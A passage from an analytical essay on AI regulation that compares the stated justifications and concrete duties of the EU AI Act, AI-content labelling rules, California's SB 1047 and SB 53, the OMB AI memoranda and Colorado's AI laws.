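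The Article 27 assessment is also easier to pass than the GDPR assessment it is modelled on. Under the GDPR, an organization that plans risky data processing must assess it and, if the risk stays high after precautions, consult the regulator before starting. Gauci describes this as a real pause in which an outside authority can stop the plan. Article 27 has no equivalent step, and a deployer only has to notify the authority of the result. The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties, including this one, so nobody yet knows what deployers will write in their assessments.

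Article 86 is the best evidence against pure relabelling. It lets people ask the deployer to explain a decision that a high-risk system in one of the listed fields contributed to, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it harmed their health, safety or rights. The explanation must be clear and cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This does not make the system safer, so a drafter concerned only with product safety would have no reason to include it.

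Kaminski and Selbst nevertheless write that the Act contains no individual right of redress. The statements are compatible. A rejected applicant can learn what happened from an explanation and can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85, but neither entitles them to a new decision or to money. The authorities that receive complaints check products on the market and don't decide individual cases about rights. For either of those remedies, the applicant would have to go to court under another law, such as one against discrimination, where the explanation could be valuable.

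Under Article 99, a company can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover for breaching certain listed duties. The list includes the providers' duties but not those in Articles 27 and 86, so national law sets the penalties for breaching those. The exceptions therefore show that a concern for rights produced some new duties, but with weaker penalties than the duties that came from product law.

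The EU law scholars Almada and Petit (2025) take a middle position that fits this pattern better than either "rights-based" or "relabelled". In *The EU AI Act*, they describe the Act as a hybrid of product safety and fundamental rights protection, which have different structures and can undermine each other if lawmakers ignore the difference. They connect this problem to three familiar ideas about law and technology. The pacing problem is that law changes more slowly than technology. The regulatory lens is the set of concepts through which regulators see a problem, and it can leave parts of the problem out. Path dependence is the tendency of institutions to keep doing what they already know how to do. In another summary of the work, they call the Act a "medley" that risks delivering too little of both kinds of protection.

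Path dependence explains the Act without any hidden motive. The EU had decades of experience certifying goods and little certifying hiring software, so officials extended the existing system for goods to software.

### Why the same tools turn up everywhere

In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell gave a general account of this kind of borrowing. They described three pressures that make organizations in the same field grow alike, a process they called institutional isomorphism. Coercive pressure comes from bodies that an organization depends on. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, since copying a respected peer is safer than inventing something. Normative pressure comes from professionals who trained together and carry the same ideas from one employer to the next.

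All three mechanisms plausibly operate among AI regulators. A country whose companies want to sell in Europe has a reason to write rules that resemble the EU's. Officials who have never regulated AI look to officials who have. The same law firms, consultants and standards engineers advise several governments. None of them depends on the reason a government gives for its law.

An impact assessment requires an organisation to write down the likely harm before going ahead. That core requirement has stayed the same while the stated reasons for it have changed from protecting nature to privacy, then fair procedure, then competitiveness. Congress required US federal agencies to write environmental impact statements in a law that took effect in 1970. Privacy officials adapted the idea in the 1990s, and the EU made a version compulsory for risky data processing in the GDPR. By the mid-2020s, Canada's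 directive on automated decisions, both OMB memoranda and Article 27 of the AI Act also required impact assessments.

Jan-Peter Voß and Arno Simons studied the people who supply a policy tool, whereas isomorphism describes the regulators who adopt it. Their 2014 study of emissions trading described an "instrument constituency", the economists, brokers, officials and advocates who develop a tool together and come to depend on its use for income or standing. Daniel Béland and Michael Howlett argued in 2016 that such groups therefore look for problems to attach their solution to.

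Records of a digital file's origin are a good candidate for relabelling in AI policy. In 2019 Adobe, with *The New York Times* and Twitter, began an initiative to attach such records to images, partly so that creators would get credit for their work. In 2021 Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others set up the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which publishes a technical standard for the records. A camera or program signs a file cryptographically and records what made or edited it, so that anyone with the right software can check. Supporters have since offered the same records as an answer to fake news, election deepfakes and fraud. They may be right each time, because knowing where a file came from is useful for all of these purposes.

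That possibility limits what either theory can show. Two countries that require seat belts may have copied each other, or both may have noticed that seat belts work. A shared safeguard is evidence of relabelling only if the laws' justifications really differ and would lead a careful drafter to choose different safeguards.

### One requirement under five justifications

Rules on labelling AI-generated content allow a closer check, because China, the EU, California, South Korea and India all have them but justify them differently. The rules use visible labels, or spoken ones in audio, to inform people that AI made the content, and hidden marks that software can detect. A hidden mark is either metadata in the file or a watermark in the content itself. Metadata is easy to add, but a screenshot removes it.

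| Rules and start date | Reason given | Who must label | Technical form | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, labelling measures, September 1, 2025 | Healthy development of AI, lawful rights of citizens and organizations, public interest | Generating services, platforms and users who post | Visible or audible label, plus metadata that identifies the provider | No fine of their own, as regulators apply existing laws |
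| EU, Article 50 of the AI Act, August 2, 2026 | Misinformation, manipulation, fraud, impersonation and consumer deception | Providers of generators, and deployers who publish deepfakes or some texts on public matters | Machine-readable mark from the provider, visible disclosure from the deployer | Up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover |
| California, AI Transparency Act, August 2, 2026 | None beyond the title | Providers whose generators have over 1 million monthly users | Hidden mark in images, video and audio, an optional visible label, and a free detection tool | $5,000 per violation, with each day counting separately |
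| South Korea, AI Basic Act, January 22, 2026 | Rights and dignity, quality of life, national competitiveness | Businesses that offer generative AI | Notice to users, which must be clear to a person for realistic fakes | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000), after a grace period of at least a year |
| India, amended IT rules, February 20, 2026 | A safe, trusted and accountable internet | Services that offer generating tools, and large social media platforms | Prominent label, plus permanent metadata where feasible | Loss of legal immunity for users' content |

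California's law was due to start in January 2026, but in 2025 legislators delayed it and added duties for large platforms from 2027 and for makers of cameras and recorders from 2028. In the EU, the 2026 amendments gave generators already on the market a few more months to add machine-readable marks.

At first sight, the table strongly supports the relabelling view. The five governments give reasons ranging from public order to national competitiveness, yet each adopts some form of notice that AI made the content. A document's general justification alone would not help anyone predict which governments require labels.

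The result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reasons in the table are of different kinds. South Korea's come from the purpose clause of a whole statute, while the EU's come from a recital about the labelling duty alone. When officials explain the labelling duty, they tend to give the same reason, that people mistake synthetic content for real content. India's ministry cited deepfakes, impersonation and fraud when it proposed its rules in 2025, and Chinese officials complained of rumors and false information. If all five share that narrow reason, the view that reasons shape duties would also predict similar duties. Coding each law by its general purpose can therefore make a duty look relabelled even when its specific purpose is the same across laws.

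The order of events does not show who copied whom. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act already required people to disclose deepfakes. China had a labelling duty in force by January 2023, before the EU had finished its text. Either regulator could have borrowed from the other, or from the companies then promoting provenance standards.

The laws differ much more in their details, including who does the work, than in the basic requirement. Chinese platforms must look for hidden marks in what users upload and add a warning to content that seems synthetic even if it has no mark. California's original law makes the generator's provider responsible for everything, including revoking a customer's license within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the hidden mark. The EU divides the work between provider and deployer, the same two roles it uses for high-risk systems. India's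 largest platforms must ask users whether a post is synthetic and take technical steps to check the answer.

China and California both require a hidden mark that identifies the company behind the system, but the Chinese rules also make it easier to trace the user, which the Californian rules try to prevent. A Chinese service may give a user a file without a visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling it, but the service must keep a record of the request for at least six months. In California the user chooses whether to have a visible label, and the detection tool that providers must offer may not reveal personal information about whoever made the content.

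Bradford's contrast between a state-driven and a market-driven model would have predicted this difference quite well, but the laws' stated reasons would not. China's purpose clause mentions the lawful rights of citizens, and California's law has no purpose clause. A reader who compared the laws only on their stated purposes might have expected stronger privacy protection in China.

Each government bases its penalties on powers it already had. India's rules come under a statute that protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so platforms that break the rules risk losing that protection. California put its law in the state's business code and left enforcement to the attorney general and local government lawyers, who can sue for civil penalties. The Chinese regulators who issued the measures already supervised platforms under cybersecurity and content rules and did not need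 a new fine.

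## The view that politics, industry and legal powers decide both

If governments base their penalties on powers they already have, those powers may also explain other parts of their AI laws, including their justifications. The third view is that political conditions produce both a law's justification and its duties, so the two can be correlated without either causing the other, which statisticians call confounding.

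Suppose two parties pass 100 AI laws between them, half justified by rights and half by competitiveness. Of the rights-based laws, 38 require a human to review AI decisions, compared with 17 of the others. The link between justification and human review looks strong across all 100 laws, but not within each party's laws.

| Party in power | Rights-based laws | Of these, with human review | Competitiveness-based laws | Of these, with human review |
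|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | 40 | 36 (90 percent) | 10 | 9 (90 percent) |
| Party B | 10 | 2 (20 percent) | 40 | 8 (20 percent) |

Party A usually requires human review and Party B usually doesn't, whatever reason either gives. Party A also tends to justify its laws by citing rights. Someone who knew only a law's justification could guess its duties fairly well, because the justification is a clue to which party passed the law. But persuading Party B to write about rights would not change the duties in its laws.

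Party control is only one possible cause of both the justification and the safeguards. Companies can block a duty and also push drafters towards softer language. Advisers who work on several texts carry their account of the danger and their preferred remedies from one to the next. The choice of agency may also matter, since an emergency office will probably want incident reports and a civil rights agency bias tests, and each will describe the problem in terms of its own job.

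Constitutional limits can also lead directly to the reasons a law gives. The EU's treaties pushed the AI Act's drafters towards the language of the internal market. California's constitution requires any statute that limits public access to official records to include findings explaining why. Legislators added such findings to both of the state's bills on frontier models, SB 1047 and SB 53, because they had already chosen to keep some company documents and reports confidential.

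### One author and one justification, but different duties

The two California bills are the best available test because they have so much in common. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both, and both went to Governor Gavin Newsom. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) opens its findings with California's lead in AI, as SB 53 does, and then describes the danger of models that help create weapons of mass destruction or cyberweapons. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, and signed SB 53 exactly a year later.

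| Duty | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, signed |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down promptly, before they start training it | No such duty |
| Customer checks | Operators of large computing clusters must identify customers who buy enough computing power to train a covered model, and assess whether they plan to | No duties on computing providers |
| Audits | An independent audit every year from 2026 | None, but developers disclose whether they used outside evaluators |
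| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Largest civil penalty | 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 percent for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

The SB 1047 penalty for a model that cost $100 million to train could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. SB 1047 would also have banned the release of any covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and SB 53 contains no such ban.

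Incident reporting requirements narrowed in another way. SB 1047 would have required developers to report events, such as the theft of a model, that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Legislators limited several of SB 53's reporting categories to incidents that cause actual harm. That change counts against the first view, which predicts that catastrophic-risk laws will require reports of near misses.

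The first view is still partly right. Both bills rely on a computing threshold, written safety plans and incident reports, and neither gives ordinary people notice or an appeal, as one would expect of catastrophic-risk laws. The justification therefore predicted the kind of duties in both bills well, but not how demanding they would be.

### What Newsom objected to and what he signed

Newsom (2024) vetoed SB 1047 but accepted the reason for it, agreeing with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" about smaller ones. He also complained that it ignored whether a system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data, and that it was not based on evidence.

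The next bill, SB 53, neither covers smaller models nor considers how people use models, although these objections, taken literally, called for both. It keeps SB 1047's computing threshold and reserves its main duties for developers with very large revenues. Three trade associations (the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet) pointed out that this would miss small companies with dangerous models.

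The positions of the large AI companies predicted the outcome better. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic cautiously supported it (Axios, *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, 2024). *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes an "intense lobbying campaign" against the bill. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and neither OpenAI nor Google opposed it (Brookings, *What is California's AI safety law?*). Anthropic told legislators that SB 53 would formalize practices it and other leading developers already followed, without what it called the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before.

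Industry also influenced some of the details. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) added a revenue threshold of $100 million, a figure Anthropic had used in its own policy proposal nine days earlier. By September legislators had raised it to $500 million. The California Legislature's (2025) analysis for the final vote listed thirteen recent amendments, nearly all of which narrowed or weakened the bill. Legislators cut the top penalty from $10 million to $1 million, took contractors out of the whistleblower protections, and let companies send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments for models used internally, where an earlier draft had required publication. They also removed the attorney general's power to redefine which developers the law covers. The Department of Technology can now only recommend such changes to the Legislature.

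That analysis does not record who asked for each cut, so the case for lobbying is circumstantial. Some of the cuts had other plausible explanations. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, critics argued that a shutdown duty was technically infeasible and would obstruct open-source development, and a developer can't switch off copies of a model that other people have downloaded. The three trade associations still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further, and called even the $1 million penalty excessive. Wiener also knew that Newsom could veto a second bill. Newsom may not have got the law he wanted, since the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes him as saying that SB 53 "does a little, not enough".

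### The California report

To address the problem of evidence, Newsom relied on a group of academics after the veto to work out a better approach. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the group, which published its results in June 2025.

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) take no position on any bill. They recommend that companies disclose what they know about their models and that outsiders check it, an approach they call "trust but verify". They also recommend protecting whistleblowers and collecting reports of harm after release. They write that transparency is often not enough by itself, because developers can disclose only what they know, and they call third-party risk assessment "essential".

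Legislators presented SB 53 as a way to implement these recommendations. That gives the first view a reasonable defense. SB 1047's findings describe dangerous models, while SB 53's findings add that companies know much more than the public about the risks. A law aimed at hidden information should require disclosure, so perhaps the duties changed because the stated problem changed.

The problem with this defense is that legislators adopted only part of the report's diagnosis. One of the report's principles names three instruments for increasing transparency: whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing. The July 2025 text of SB 53 repeats that sentence as a finding, almost word for word, but omits third-party evaluations, which the bill did not then require. The Assembly committee added an audit duty that month but left the finding unchanged.

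This is a small edit, and nobody has explained it publicly. The simplest reading is that someone trimmed the justification to fit the duties. If so, the safeguards shaped the justification, which neither the first view nor simple confounding would predict. A coder who compared SB 53's findings with its duties would see that they match, but could not tell from the text which came first.

### Third-party evaluation in four states

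Outside checks on a developer's safety work are a good requirement to compare across states, because legislators in several of them considered such checks under the same catastrophic-risk justification.

In 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection amended SB 1047 to require audits from 2028, and the version that reached Governor Newsom required them from 2026. A year later, the same committee added annual audits to SB 53. It quoted the California report at length and compared a developer that assesses itself to a student grading their own exam. It delayed the audits until 2030 to give the small auditing industry time to grow. The requirement was removed about seven weeks later.

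The committee had cited New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which it described as requiring audits, as one sign that audits mattered. But RAISE also lost its audit requirement, after what *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls "fierce opposition". New York's constitutional practice made this easier, because the governor can negotiate changes with legislators when signing a bill, whereas Newsom had to accept or reject SB 1047 as it stood. Governor Kathy Hochul signed RAISE in December 2025, the same month President Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

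Illinois, by contrast, made third-party evaluation mandatory in SB 315, approved in 2026. Michigan's HB 4668 would also require it, but as of June 2026 the bill was still far from final approval, so it is weak evidence of what a legislature will pass.

The justification can't explain these differences, since all four states gave much the same one. CSIS suggests a "lock-in effect", in which the final version of SB 53 became a benchmark that drafters elsewhere moved towards. This fits New York, and also Massachusetts, where developers would only have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators under a pending bill. It doesn't fit Illinois, where legislators kept the stronger duty even though SB 53 was already law.

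Timing could explain the exception. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model because it could find software vulnerabilities, and CSIS reports that even the White House, which had opposed such rules, briefly considered reviewing models before release. Illinois legislators may have been similarly alarmed. This is a guess, though, and one state is too few to separate the effect of timing from that of local politics.

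### The same people in different rooms

CSIS compared nine frameworks: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, the commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine include a written safety framework, some form of publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation.

The usual explanation for such similarity is Bradford's "Brussels effect", in which other countries and companies adopt EU rules because of the size of the EU's market. CSIS thinks this is unlikely here. Drafters in most states took their computing threshold from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which EU negotiators also used as a benchmark. CSIS argues that the texts evolved together because the same companies, academics and civil society groups worked on them between 2023 and 2025.

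Some of the same people, groups and companies were involved in several of these efforts. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047, reviewed a draft of the California report and chaired a working group on the EU code. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, was vice chair of another EU code working group. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action responded to the veto with a joint release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). The last two groups then sponsored SB 53. State legislators coordinated with each other, and only a few companies can afford to build frontier models, so the same ones commented everywhere.

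This is a plausible common cause, though CSIS supports it with examples and does not test it. The shared duties also appear in both texts that companies agreed to or wrote themselves, so the duties that spread furthest are the ones leading companies had already accepted. Shared participants can't explain why Illinois kept an evaluation duty that California dropped, so the differences need a local explanation.

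The overlap also reduces how much evidence these laws provide. Four states might all justify a law by catastrophic risk and require a safety framework. If they borrowed from the same people and from each other, they provide closer to one confirmation than four that the reason predicts the duty. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who raised it in the 1880s about customs that neighboring societies might have copied from each other.

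### When opposition depends on the reason

A serious objection to treating industry opposition as a rival explanation is that companies may fight some justifications harder than others. The justification would then affect the duties through the opposition it provokes. An analyst who compared only laws that faced equal opposition would remove that effect and wrongly conclude that there was none.

California provides some evidence against this, at least for one justification. Companies that fought SB 1047 did not fight SB 53, although both bills were about catastrophic risk, so they seem to have objected mainly to the duties. The complaint that too few qualified auditors exist also persisted when the justification changed. The committee noted that people had raised it about bills such as AB 1018, which concerns automated decisions about individuals.

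The objection is stronger on the question of who has a reason to lobby. A catastrophic-risk law can be limited to a handful of developers, some of which already publish safety plans and may welcome a rule that binds their competitors, as Anthropic said it did. A law about discrimination has to reach the employers, lenders and landlords who use AI, because the discrimination happens in their decisions. Colorado's 2024 act, which legislators have since replaced, put duties on these users as well as on developers, which gave far more businesses a reason to object. A law's justification may therefore weaken its duties by increasing the number of companies that have to comply.

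## Two American rulebooks rewritten under a new justification

SB 1047 and SB 53 shared a justification but imposed different duties. Twice in just over a year, American officials instead kept the subject of their rules and changed the reason for regulating it. In April 2025 OMB replaced its rules on federal agencies' use of AI, and in May 2026 Colorado's legislators replaced their law on AI in decisions about individuals. The two sets of rules cover many of the same decisions, such as whom to hire and who gets a public benefit.

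Neither original rulebook had much time to operate. Agencies had to adopt the safeguards in OMB's 2024 memorandum by December 1, 2024, and OMB rescinded the memorandum four months later. Colorado's attorney general declined to enforce the state's 2024 law in the summer of 2026, after a federal lawsuit challenged it, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026). This section therefore mostly compares the texts. For the federal memoranda, public inventories of AI systems also give some idea of how many systems each one covered.

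### OMB's new reasons

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) replaced the 2024 memorandum, which began with risks to rights and safety. The new memorandum tells agencies to adopt AI faster and remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements". When the White House (2025) announced the change, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed slow adoption on bureaucracy and outdated procurement, and promised efficient spending and more public trust.

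The justification for the safeguards also changed. OMB put them in a chapter on "fostering public trust", so protecting people became a way to get them to accept rapid adoption. OMB also promised to maintain "strong safeguards for civil rights, civil liberties, and privacy". Under the coding rule set out earlier, competitiveness is the dominant justification and rights are secondary.

### What survived and what went

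The 2024 memorandum divided risky systems into "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI. It set nine minimum practices for both and six more for rights-impacting AI only. In 2025 OMB merged the two into a single category, high-impact AI, with seven practices.

| Duty | 2024 memorandum | 2025 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Required before use. Agencies should not use AI whose benefits do not meaningfully outweigh its risks | Required before use, now with a cost analysis and the signature of the official who accepts the risk |
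| Testing before use | In conditions as close as possible to real use | Must reflect expected real-world outcomes |
| Monitoring | Ongoing, with human review at least once a year | Ongoing, with periodic human review and no minimum frequency |
| Human oversight | Agencies identify decisions that AI may not make without extra oversight | Oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" |
| Independent review | The reviewer must ensure that benefits outweigh risks | The reviewer records concerns for the official who accepts the risk |
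| Appeals | Human consideration and a possible remedy, for rights-impacting AI only | Human review and a chance to appeal, for all high-impact AI |
| Discrimination | Test for disparities between groups, mitigate them, and stop using the AI for decisions if unlawful discrimination can't be adequately mitigated | Document and plan for effects such as unlawful discrimination, and monitor for breaches of civil rights law |
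| Notice | To people who use a service that relies on AI, and to anyone it adversely affects | None outside pilots |
| Opt-out | A human alternative, where practicable | None outside pilots |
| Non-compliance | Stop using the system | Stop using the system |

The last row shows the most important requirement that survived the rewrite. Under both memoranda, an agency that skips the required practices must stop using the system unless it has a waiver. But the 2024 text, as AGORA reproduces it, also barred agencies from using AI in several other situations, for example if testing failed to show the expected benefits or if public consultation showed that a use would do more harm than good. OMB's 2025 replacement has only a general instruction to stop when "proper risk mitigation is not possible". An agency that has completed the paperwork can now use a system of doubtful net benefit if an official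 accepts the risk in writing.

Independent review weakened in the same way. Both memoranda require a reviewer who did not help develop the system but who may work for the agency. In 2024 the reviewer had to be satisfied that the system worked as intended and that its benefits outweighed its risks, whereas in 2025 the reviewer has to point out gaps and someone else decides whether they matter.

The change to appeals is harder to score. OMB extended the appeal requirement to safety-impacting systems, with a qualifier about as loose as before ("where practicable" in 2024, "when appropriate" in 2025). But it dropped the requirement for another form of human oversight when an agency could not offer an appeal. Removing the notice requirement weakens appeals more. Someone refused a benefit will normally still hear about the refusal, but the agency no longer has to tell them that software contributed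 to it, so they have less reason to ask a human to check the software's part.

The 2025 test for waiving a practice is identical, word for word, to the earlier one, though Langevin's *Who Governs Government AI?* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes it as broader and more permissive. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a practice if following it would increase the overall risk to rights or safety, or would unacceptably obstruct critical operations. Both versions also give the officer 30 days to report a waiver to OMB.

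The pilot exemption, which Langevin also criticizes, is a real change. The 2024 memorandum encouraged agencies to use pilots for the last stage of testing, but exempted only narrow activities such as evaluating a vendor. Under the 2025 version, a pilot is exempt from the minimum practices if it is limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer certifies it, and the agency applies the practices where practicable. OMB does not define "limited". The exemption could matter a lot, because most of the AI uses that agencies list are still in pilots or earlier stages. Yet pilots are also the only uses for which notice and opt-out remain. Where possible, people who may encounter a pilot should be able to join or leave it, with enough notice to make an informed decision.

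### How much continuity there is

Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, compared the two texts and found the continuity more striking than the differences. OMB kept the definition of AI, the chief AI officers, the public inventories, and the basic rule that agencies must follow minimum practices or stop using the AI. The 2025 memorandum is about a third shorter, at roughly 9,700 words against 14,700, and Friedler and Selbst often can't tell whether a missing sentence reflects a policy decision or an effort to cut words. For example, the 2024 version told agencies to show that AI suited a task better than alternative strategies, while the 2025 version asks for a comparison with existing processes. That change could be an edit for length or a lower standard.

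They identify two main changes. The first is a shift from the individual to risk regulation, which they connect to Kaminski's argument that AI laws around the world are converging on managing risk. Merging rights with safety is part of this shift, and the loss of notice and opt-out is its clearest sign.

The second change is that equity and bias have lower priority. Neither word appears in the 2025 text. The 2024 memorandum covered "harmful bias" whether or not it was already illegal, whereas its replacement focuses on unlawful discrimination. The administration also defines unlawful discrimination narrowly. In 2025 President Trump issued an order rejecting disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral practice can be discriminatory because of its effects. That doctrine is especially important for software, since few agencies would deliberately build a system to discriminate.

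Sorelle Friedler is not a neutral judge of this. Friedler worked in the Biden White House, contributed to the 2024 memorandum and co-wrote the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, the 2022 White House white paper behind much of it. When the article ends by describing the memorandum's "lasting legacy", it partly credits Friedler's own work. Still, readers can check the article's central finding against the two texts, and it holds up for the organizational duties. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* also emphasizes continuity and traces it to executive orders from Trump's first term.

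Langevin disagrees, arguing that the change of category "is not merely semantic" because it determines which systems need safeguards and signals to contractors and state governments what to take seriously. I think the two positions are closer than they sound, since Friedler and Selbst mostly ask which practices remain, while Langevin asks how much freedom agencies have in applying them. Langevin's best evidence comes from the agencies' own compliance plans. The Department of Labor had written an impact assessment form, but its completed assessments did not appear to be public. A small agency that supervises offenders in Washington, D.C., was still working out how its AI governance body would operate. Neither expected to need any waivers. Such unevenness is not new, though, as Langevin also cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40 percent of the actions required under earlier federal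 AI rules.

### Why so much stayed

Some of the continuity comes from requirements that Congress set and that would have bound any administration. The AI in Government Act of 2020, which mentions civil rights and bias, required OMB to issue guidance on federal AI, and Congress repeated the requirement in 2022. The 2022 statute required OMB to draw on an executive order that Trump had signed in late 2020, which lists nine principles and which neither president has revoked. Congress has also written the public inventory into law.

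They don't explain everything. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked on returning to office, listed six practices for the first memorandum to include where appropriate:

- public consultation;
- checks on data quality;
- assessment and mitigation of disparate impacts and algorithmic discrimination;
- notice that an agency is using AI;
- continuous monitoring;
- human consideration and remedies for adverse decisions.

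If the six duties had depended on that order, they would probably all have ended with it, but four remain in some form. Notice and the duty to mitigate disparate impacts were cut back the most.

Friedler and Selbst offer more practical explanations. Some of the same officials served in more than one administration, and nobody wanted to repeat the work of drafting the original and taking public comments. They also think that any government would need this type of document, which they call an intermediate instrument. Federal agencies use AI for tasks as different as spotting invasive bullfrogs and estimating veterans' risk of suicide. OMB can't write separate rules for thousands of systems and doesn't have specialists in each field, so it asks for steps that a generalist can check, such as a test, a form or a signature.

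This is a good argument for the relabelling view because it gives a reason the same tools would survive a change of aims even if no one cared much about them. But other tools were possible, since Canadian officials solved the same problem with a questionnaire that produces a risk score, which agencies can lower by reporting mitigation measures. OMB applied the same list of practices to every covered system.

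Some of the wording survived too. The *Blueprint*, a civil rights document, called for "timely human consideration and remedy" when an automated system fails. OMB's 2024 memorandum required "timely human consideration and potential remedy", and the 2025 version, a memorandum about American dominance, requires "a timely human review and a chance to appeal".

### How many systems the safeguards cover

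Even an unchanged safeguard protects fewer people if it covers fewer systems. The main test for coverage is whether an AI output serves as a "principal basis" for a decision or action with significant effects on rights or safety. A risk score that largely settles whether someone gets parole meets the test. If an official considers the score along with an interview, a file and a lawyer's letter, it is hard to say whether the test is met.

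Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution calls the test "extremely narrow" in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Friedler told FedScoop that the test makes little technical sense, because AI usually informs a human, and that asking whether AI is part of the decision process would be easier. These are fair criticisms, but they apply to both memoranda, since the 2024 definitions also used "principal basis". The *Blueprint*'s test was broader, covering systems with the potential to "meaningfully impact" people.

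OMB narrowed the set of uses that agencies must presume to be risky. Both memoranda list such uses, including screening job applicants. In 2024 the presumption applied if AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome. In 2025 it applies only if AI is a principal basis for the decision. The new list also omits some uses, such as maintaining the integrity of elections and various uses in education, although a system in those areas can still meet the general definition.

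Suppose an agency buys software that ranks job applicants, and a manager reads the files before choosing. The ranking would very likely influence the result, so under the 2024 rules the agency would have to presume the software was covered. Only the chief AI officer could decide otherwise, after a documented risk assessment, and would have to report the decision to OMB within 30 days. Under the 2025 rules, an "appropriate agency official" can conclude that the ranking is not a principal basis for the hiring decision and notify the chief AI officer in writing. The agency gives OMB the reasoning if OMB asks for it.

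The inventories, which leave out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, give a rough measure of the effect. According to FedScoop, about 16 percent of the uses listed for 2024 were rights- or safety-impacting. For 2025, agencies labelled 445 of 3,611 uses (12 percent) high-impact.

NASA distorts this comparison. Its entries rose from 18 to 425, which the agency attributed to more complete reporting of research projects. Only one of the 425 is high-impact. Without NASA, 444 of 3,186 entries are high-impact, or about 14 percent. NASA's 18 entries in 2024 were too few to affect that year's share much, so about half of the apparent fall comes from NASA's reporting.

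The remaining two percentage points could easily come from reclassification. Agencies listed 110 uses that they first presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not, and Wirtschafter found that many of them gave the "principal basis" test as the reason. Counting all 110 as covered would bring the 2025 share without NASA to about 17 percent, slightly above the 2024 figure of 16 percent. That comparison is too generous, because the 2024 figure leaves out any presumed uses that chief AI officers excluded that year, but the 110 are more than enough to account for the drop.

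About 100 more systems now need the minimum practices than in 2024, even though they are a smaller share of the total. The inventory grew by nearly 70 percent, which implies a little over 2,100 uses in 2024, of which roughly 340 were covered. These figures depend on the agencies' own labels. The Department of Health and Human Services has the longest inventory and reported very few high-impact uses. Around the April 2026 deadline for complying with the minimum practices or stopping, several agencies edited their inventories, and some removed the high-impact label. Some of those changes may have been correct, since a deadline makes people look properly at each system, but it also gives them a reason to prefer the label that involves less work.

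### Colorado's first law

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) was about discrimination. It defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact, on grounds such as race, age or disability, that results from the use of AI. The law covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in decisions about education, jobs, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. Developers and deployers of these systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of discrimination.

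The other organizational duties mostly supported the duty of reasonable care. The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), its official summary of the law, explains that a court would presume a deployer had used reasonable care if it had met a list of requirements, including a risk management program, an impact assessment, an annual review and several kinds of notice. The attorney general could still try to rebut that presumption by proving that the deployer had been careless.

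Governor Jared Polis signed the law with reservations and asked legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, the National Law Review reported. Two years later they passed a replacement, which Polis signed on May 14, 2026.

### What Colorado kept

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a decision about a person. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

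| Duty | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Developers and deployers | None |
| Risk management program, impact assessment and annual review | Deployers | None |
| Report discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovering it | None |
| Tell people that they are talking to an AI system | Any business whose AI interacts with consumers | None |
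| Documentation for deployers | Developers | Developers |
| Notice of AI in an important decision | Deployers | Deployers, who may use a prominent public notice |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | The principal reasons, including the AI's contribution | The decision and the AI's role, within 30 days, with more detail on request |
| Correction of personal data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | If technically feasible | To the extent commercially reasonable |

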